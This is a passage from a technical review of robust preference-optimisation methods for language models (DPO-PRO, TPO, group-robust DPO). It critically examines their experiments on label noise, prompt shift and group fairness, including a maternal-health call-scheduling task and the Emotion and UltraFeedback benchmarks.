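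These values depend on a reward function, a line of code that assigns each mother a number based on her engagement, age, income, education and other features. The language model writes this line from an instruction such as "prioritize older individuals". A preference pair consists of two reward functions for the same instruction, and the better one leads to calls that serve the instruction better.

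GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 candidate functions for each of 190 instructions, and the simulation computed each function's results. The same model, rather than health workers, then labelled 50 pairs per instruction, comparing each pair ten times using the code and the totals for each age, income and education group.

The differences GPT-4o-mini had to judge could be tiny. In one example, the instruction was to focus on highly educated mothers. Graduates and postgraduates accounted for 9.5% of the education total under one function and 9.9% under the other. The model chose the second, which was arguably right, but a person would have had trouble seeing much difference.

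GPT-4o-mini also judged the final results by comparing the calls from each trained model's function with those from a function in the training data. High scores therefore show agreement with GPT-4o-mini, including any biases it has. The trained model was Llama 3 8B, and DPO-PRO used a radius of 0.1.

| Training labels | Plain DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
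| α = 0.3 | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

Both texts report these win rates, but the workshop paper calls α = 0.3 low noise and the preprint calls it high noise. The preprint adds error ranges of about two points. It also splits the results into eight kinds of instruction, and DPO-PRO beat the baselines under noise in five of them.

DPO-PRO was the worst method on the original labels and the best on the noisy ones. Robust methods normally lose some performance on clean labels, but 20 points is a lot, and robustness doesn't explain why adding noise raised DPO-PRO's own win rate by 29 points. The target margins may explain these results. With ten judge queries per pair, a unanimous vote becomes a label of 0.7 at α = 0.3, which has a target margin of 0.22. A 9–1 vote has a target of 0.04, and every closer vote has a target of zero. The DPO-PRO model should therefore have stayed near the reference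 model, and its 63.9% may be roughly what the reference model would have scored. If so, plain DPO on clean labels made the model worse, and this experiment is mainly evidence against preference training on these labels.

### Comparison with repeated self-correction

The preprint also compares DPO-PRO with the Decision-Language Model (DLM), an earlier system for the same task. In DLM, a language model writes a reward function, the system simulates the result, and the model revises the function based on the simulation. This repeats for several rounds, with no preference training.

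DLM scored higher than DPO-PRO on both measures. Its win rate was 35.5% against 32.2%, a difference well within the error ranges of about five points each. Its reward under human-designed functions was 6,073 against 5,687, a gap of 6%, or about 2.7 standard errors if the published ranges are standard errors. The reward deserves more weight than the win rate because it is the only measure in the public-health experiment that does not depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments. There are no reward results for plain DPO or Dr. DPO, so this measure can't show whether robustness helped.

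Kim and colleagues argue that DPO-PRO is still the more practical choice. DLM's repeated simulations take longer as the number of mothers grows, while the trained model writes its function once. A nonprofit can also run an eight-billion-parameter model itself, without sending sensitive data to an outside company. Plain DPO has these advantages too, and DPO-PRO relied on the DLM pipeline for the candidate functions in its training data.

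### What the trained models wrote

Kim and colleagues print reward functions for two instructions to show how the models differ after training on noisy labels. The first instruction was to prefer both young and elderly mothers. Plain DPO's function gives 3 points for the two youngest age groups or the oldest, 2 points for any of the three lowest education levels, and 1 point for any of the three lowest income levels. DPO-PRO's function leaves out income and the third education level. It is closer to the instruction but still rewards low education, which the instruction did not mention.

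The second instruction was to prioritise midday calls and mothers registered through an NGO. Plain DPO's function gives registered mothers 3 points if they prefer calls between 10:30 and 12:30, and 2 points if they prefer calls between 12:30 and 3:00. DPO-PRO's function rewards only the later slot. Kim and colleagues see this as a cautious reading of an ambiguous instruction and attribute plain DPO's broader readings to accidental patterns in the noisy data.

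However, the difference may not affect any mother. All four functions add the points for age and education to the engagement score s, which is 1 for an engaged mother and 0 otherwise. Under DPO-PRO's first function, a young mother outside the two lowest education groups scores 4 points when engaged and 3 when not. A middle-aged mother with the same education scores 1 and 0. Engagement adds one point in both cases, so a call that is equally likely to engage either mother is equally valuable for both. A call does not change a mother's age or education, so the points for them cancel out of the Whittle index. Taken as printed, all four functions therefore produce the same calls as a function that ignores the instruction and counts only engagement. Multiplying the points by s instead of adding them would allow the instruction to affect the calls.

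## Are labels the part of the data that most needs protection?

DPO-PRO is the right tool only if errors in the labels matter more than errors in the prompts and responses. Kim and colleagues argue that label errors do matter more, because developers control the prompts and responses and can reduce uncertainty about them with more data, while people will keep disagreeing about which response is better.

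But people can disagree about a pair even when q is known precisely. A thousand votes on the necklace pair would still be split, but they would determine q to within about three percentage points. They would not remove a systematic error or account for a later change in what people want, but prompts have the same limitations. A million prompts from 2024 give a precise picture of that year's prompts but not of the prompts people will write in 2026.

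Kim and colleagues add two good reasons to distrust the labels in their public-health work: instructions such as "prioritize older individuals" are vague, and an annotator has to judge a reward function by the phone calls it leads to. They also point out that public-health datasets tend to be small, but small size is a problem for the prompts too, since 190 instructions are a small sample of what a health worker might ask for.

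Two other arguments for protecting labels seem stronger. One is that changing the mix of prompts does not change the best answer to any of them. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point for a method that treats preference training as a game. When an adversary reweights the prompts, the equation for each prompt's solution stays the same, and only their relative priority changes. In DPO, the necklace pair has the same target margin whether it makes up 1% or 50% of the data, but any change in its label moves that target. Priorities still matter in practice because one network has to fit all the prompts.

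The other argument is that developers can often see new prompts in their logs, but not which responses users would have preferred. They can therefore detect a change in prompts without new labels and collect more data where it is needed.

### What a label adjustment leaves out

Prompts change enough to matter. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They trained three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on one slice of the English prompts and tested them on another that differed in time, location or type of user. In each test, GPT-4o judged the model's responses against those of the same base model trained on data like the test prompts.

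Across 192 such shifts, the models trained on the wrong slice lost 73% of the comparisons. They lost 88% when the slices came from users who had joined at different times or who wrote prompts at different rates. These percentages count a slightly worse answer the same as a terrible one. The models also learned by imitating recorded responses rather than from preferences. Several OpenAI models had written those responses, so some of the opponents may have won because they imitated a better model.

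Better labels on the old prompts could not have supplied the missing prompts. Reweighting also cannot add a topic that is absent from the data, although Mandal and colleagues found gains of up to 3.3 points on other datasets when they reweighted whole comparisons.

Responses, by contrast, go out of date because training changes the model that writes them. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two recorded responses have changed relative to each other. Suppose, with unrealistically large numbers, that both start at 2% and training cuts the preferred one to 1% and the other to 0.1%. The margin between them rises and the loss falls, but 2.9 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) lists static preference datasets among the main weaknesses of standard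 methods.

Kim and colleagues answer that developers increasingly use iterative DPO, in which the current model keeps writing new pairs of responses for annotators to label. This is a good answer for responses, but it works for prompts only if the developer also collects new prompts.

### When is a change of users a change of labels?

A new user group can bring new prompts, new preferences or both. Suppose 60% of annotators belong to a group in which 90% prefer the long necklace answer, and the rest belong to a group in which 40% do. The combined label is 0.70. If the second group grows to 70% of users, the correct label falls to 0.55. A chi-squared radius of 0.11 covers that change. Label-only robustness can therefore protect against a shift in users when everyone judges the same pairs.

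This protection is imprecise, though, because the adversary moves every label against the model, while a real change in the user mix would affect only the pairs on which the groups disagree. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) applies this distinction by training a reward model for a minority group only on comparisons where the group's preferences differ from a general reward model's predictions.

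Group-robust training uses the group information directly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

min over θ of max over g of L(θ; D_g),

where D_g is the data from group g. At each step, the algorithm raises the weight of groups with high losses and then updates the model with those weights. The groups can be topics with separate prompts or users who judge the same prompts. Each prompt includes the group's name, so the model can learn a different answer for each group instead of one compromise.

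In simulations with 300 comparisons, Ramesh and colleagues separated the effects of a group's size and its distribution of responses. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size achieved much of the benefit of group-robust training. When the groups were equally large but had different distributions of responses, size weighting had no effect, but group-robust training still lowered the worst group's loss. This is evidence that the distribution of responses, which DPO-PRO treats as reliable, affects how well training works for each group, since some pairs of responses are harder to tell apart than others.

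Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The most popular answer in a country was the preferred response, and a random other option was the rejected one. Across five runs, the robust method improved the results for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two worst-off were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China. They attribute the gap to the base model, which already did worse on those two groups. The test can't show how to handle disagreement within a country, because using only the most popular answer as the preferred response discards that disagreement.

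Later work supports keeping groups separate. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that a single reward model gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the data, and reports smaller gaps between groups in a controlled test that learned their rewards separately. However, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether training for the worst-off group still protects a minority with very little data. Weighting a few comparisons heavily also gives more weight to their errors.

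### How TPO protects groups, prompts and labels separately

The most direct test of which factor to protect comes from Jian and Yang, because TPO has a separate ambiguity set for each of three factors and they tested the parts one at a time. The adversary chooses a distribution of the form

Σ_g ω_g · Q_g(x) · P_g(y₁, y₂ | x) · Q_g(c | x, y₁, y₂),

where ω_g is the share of group g, x the prompt, y₁ and y₂ the responses, and c the label. It controls ω and both Q terms. The responses keep their original distribution P_g, since Jian and Yang regard the pairs in an existing dataset as fixed.

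The group set limits the group mix's total-variation distance from the training mix. With two equal groups and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can change the mix to 60–40. The prompt set limits how far prompts can move in embedding space, and the label set limits the probability of flipping each label.

These choices are independent because each limit applies to only one factor. Flipping a label doesn't reduce the allowance for prompts or for other labels. Training can therefore find the worst case in stages, starting with the label for each pair, then the prompts given those labels, and finally the mix of groups.

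For example, suppose two equally large groups have one pair each, with margins of 1 and 0, and the average loss is 0.503. A label radius of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss on the first pair, which raises the average to 0.553. A group radius of 0.1 then moves weight to the second pair, whose loss is still higher, and the average rises to 0.581. The adversary can use every radius in full at the same time, so the combined set is more pessimistic than a single budget shared between the three.

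The prompt set covers only small movements in embedding space, which resemble rewording rather than a change of topic, and the group set only lets the adversary reweight groups already in the training data. TPO would not prepare a model trained only on short questions to help with debugging.

### The Emotion experiment

Jian and Yang built their test from Emotion, a dataset of short English social-media texts. They trained a reward model to score texts on five emotions and used a mixture of two reward functions to decide which of two responses was better. A clustering algorithm divided the examples into six groups of unequal size.

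They then created four shifts. The group shift made the six groups equally common, and the prompt shift replaced words with synonyms. The preference shift changed the weight on the first reward function from 0.2 to 0.8. The fourth shift combined the other three. They measured how often each model ranked the preferred response higher and averaged the results over three training runs.

Each entry below gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, followed by LLaMA-3.2-1B.

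| Training | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 86.9, 88.8 | 81.8, 88.2 | 83.2, 87.8 | 82.9, 86.9 | 82.6, 87.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8, 84.2 | 81.7, 84.7 | 82.8, 83.7 | 82.2, 82.9 | 81.3, 85.5 |
| WDPO | 84.9, 87.5 | 82.7, 87.2 | 85.1, 87.8 | 84.0, 85.3 | 84.2, 86.7 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9, 89.0 | 83.0, 88.6 | 83.5, 88.3 | 82.3, 86.9 | 82.1, 87.5 |
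| TPO, prompts only | 85.9, 89.8 | 82.8, 88.5 | 84.7, 88.7 | 85.0, 87.3 | 84.4, 87.6 |
| TPO, labels only | 85.6, 89.8 | 82.8, 89.0 | 84.3, 89.0 | 83.3, 87.4 | 83.2, 87.9 |
| Full TPO | 87.0, 90.6 | 84.6, 89.1 | 85.5, 89.1 | 85.4, 88.3 | 85.3, 88.3 |

On Qwen, protecting only the prompts worked better against a change in preferences than protecting only the labels. The prompt-only variant had an average accuracy of 85.0% and scored 83.0% on its worst group, compared with 83.3% and 80.0% for the label-only variant and 82.9% and 78.2% for plain DPO. In average accuracy, the prompt-only variant beat the label-only variant by about three standard errors, and the label-only variant beat DPO by only about 1.2, though standard errors from three runs are rough estimates.

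The Llama results are different. Under the same shift, the label-only variant scored 87.4%, the prompt-only variant 87.3% and DPO 86.9%. In the worst group, DPO scored 81.4%, and every version of TPO scored the same or at most 0.2 points lower.

Which part of TPO worked best depended on the model rather than the kind of shift. On Qwen, the prompt-only variant had higher average accuracy than the label-only one in all five columns. On Llama, the label-only variant was ahead under all four shifts, including the one that changed only the prompts. Its lead over DPO was 1.0 point with no shift but only 0.5 points when preferences changed. The parts probably worked mainly as general regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, rather than each protecting against its own kind of shift.

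Full TPO had the highest average accuracy in every column for both models, so combining the parts seems to help. Its gains on larger models are harder to interpret. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, it beat DPO by an average of 5.2 points across the four shifts, but also by 5.3 points without a shift. DPO did worse on that model than on the smaller Llama, so poor DPO settings may explain much of the gap. The Qwen2.5-3B results are better evidence of robustness, since the gain was 1.1 points without a shift and 4.0 with one. Jian and Yang did not report the single-level variants on these larger models.

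### Why the test is hard on label-only methods

The preference shift was a systematic change in what counts as better, rather than random noise or disagreement. The training labels were hard and followed one reward function. When the shift changed a pair's winner, the correct label went from 1 to 0, which is outside the label set at any radius below 1. All other recorded labels were still correct. No useful radius could have trained the model to favor the new winners, because a radius of 0.5 or more already gives every pair a target margin of zero.

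As in the poisoning test, accuracy depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure the main effect of label-only robustness, which is to limit confidence. A calibration test, or a test on real divided votes, would suit these methods better.

Jian and Yang chose the radii by average accuracy on unshifted validation data, which gives little reason to choose a large label radius. The smallest label radius they searched was 0.0001, which sets a target margin of 9.2 and is almost the same as plain DPO. In a separate test on the small Llama model, the label radius affected the results more than the group radius did, with moderate values improving them and large values making them worse.

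The size of each shift was also a choice, and a larger shift in any one factor could have made that factor look the most important. On Qwen, DPO lost 5.1 points of accuracy from the group shift, its largest loss, and 3.9 points from the preference shift. On Llama, its largest loss was 1.8 points, from the preference shift. Both preference-shift losses are small for a change in weight from 0.2 to 0.8. If that change had affected pairs at random, the losses would imply that the winner changed in about 5% of test pairs on Qwen and 2% on Llama. The real share was probably higher, because winners are most likely to change on close pairs, which the models already found difficult. Replacing words with synonyms is also mild compared with the changes in WildChat.

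### Results on general benchmarks

Jian and Yang also trained three Llama models on UltraFeedback prompts. Before training, the models wrote their own responses and a reward model labelled them. Using the models' own responses narrows the gap between old and new responses. Setting TPO's label radius to zero leaves only the group and prompt parts, so the results also measure what the label part adds. The table gives the average score across six general benchmarks.

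| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 28.3 | 37.5 | 41.8 |
| TPO, label radius 0 | 28.6 | 38.0 | 42.4 |
| TPO, smaller label radius | 28.8 | 37.8 | 43.0 |
| TPO, larger label radius | 28.6 | 38.2 | 42.1 |

The two radii were 0.005 and 0.01 for the 8B model, and 0.01 and 0.05 for the others. The group and prompt parts together added 0.3 to 0.6 points. Adding the label part then changed the average by −0.3 to +0.6 points, with no consistent direction across radii. Dr. DPO, which Jian and Yang tested only on the 1B model, scored 29.0 there, slightly higher than TPO.

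The label part had a clearer effect on individual benchmarks. It raised the score for following explicit instructions in five of six comparisons, by up to 2.3 points, and lowered the score for hard mathematics in all six, by up to 1.6 points. Jian and Yang give no error bars for these scores. This pattern would make sense if the reward model's labels were less reliable for instruction following than for mathematics, but the experiment did not measure label quality in either area.
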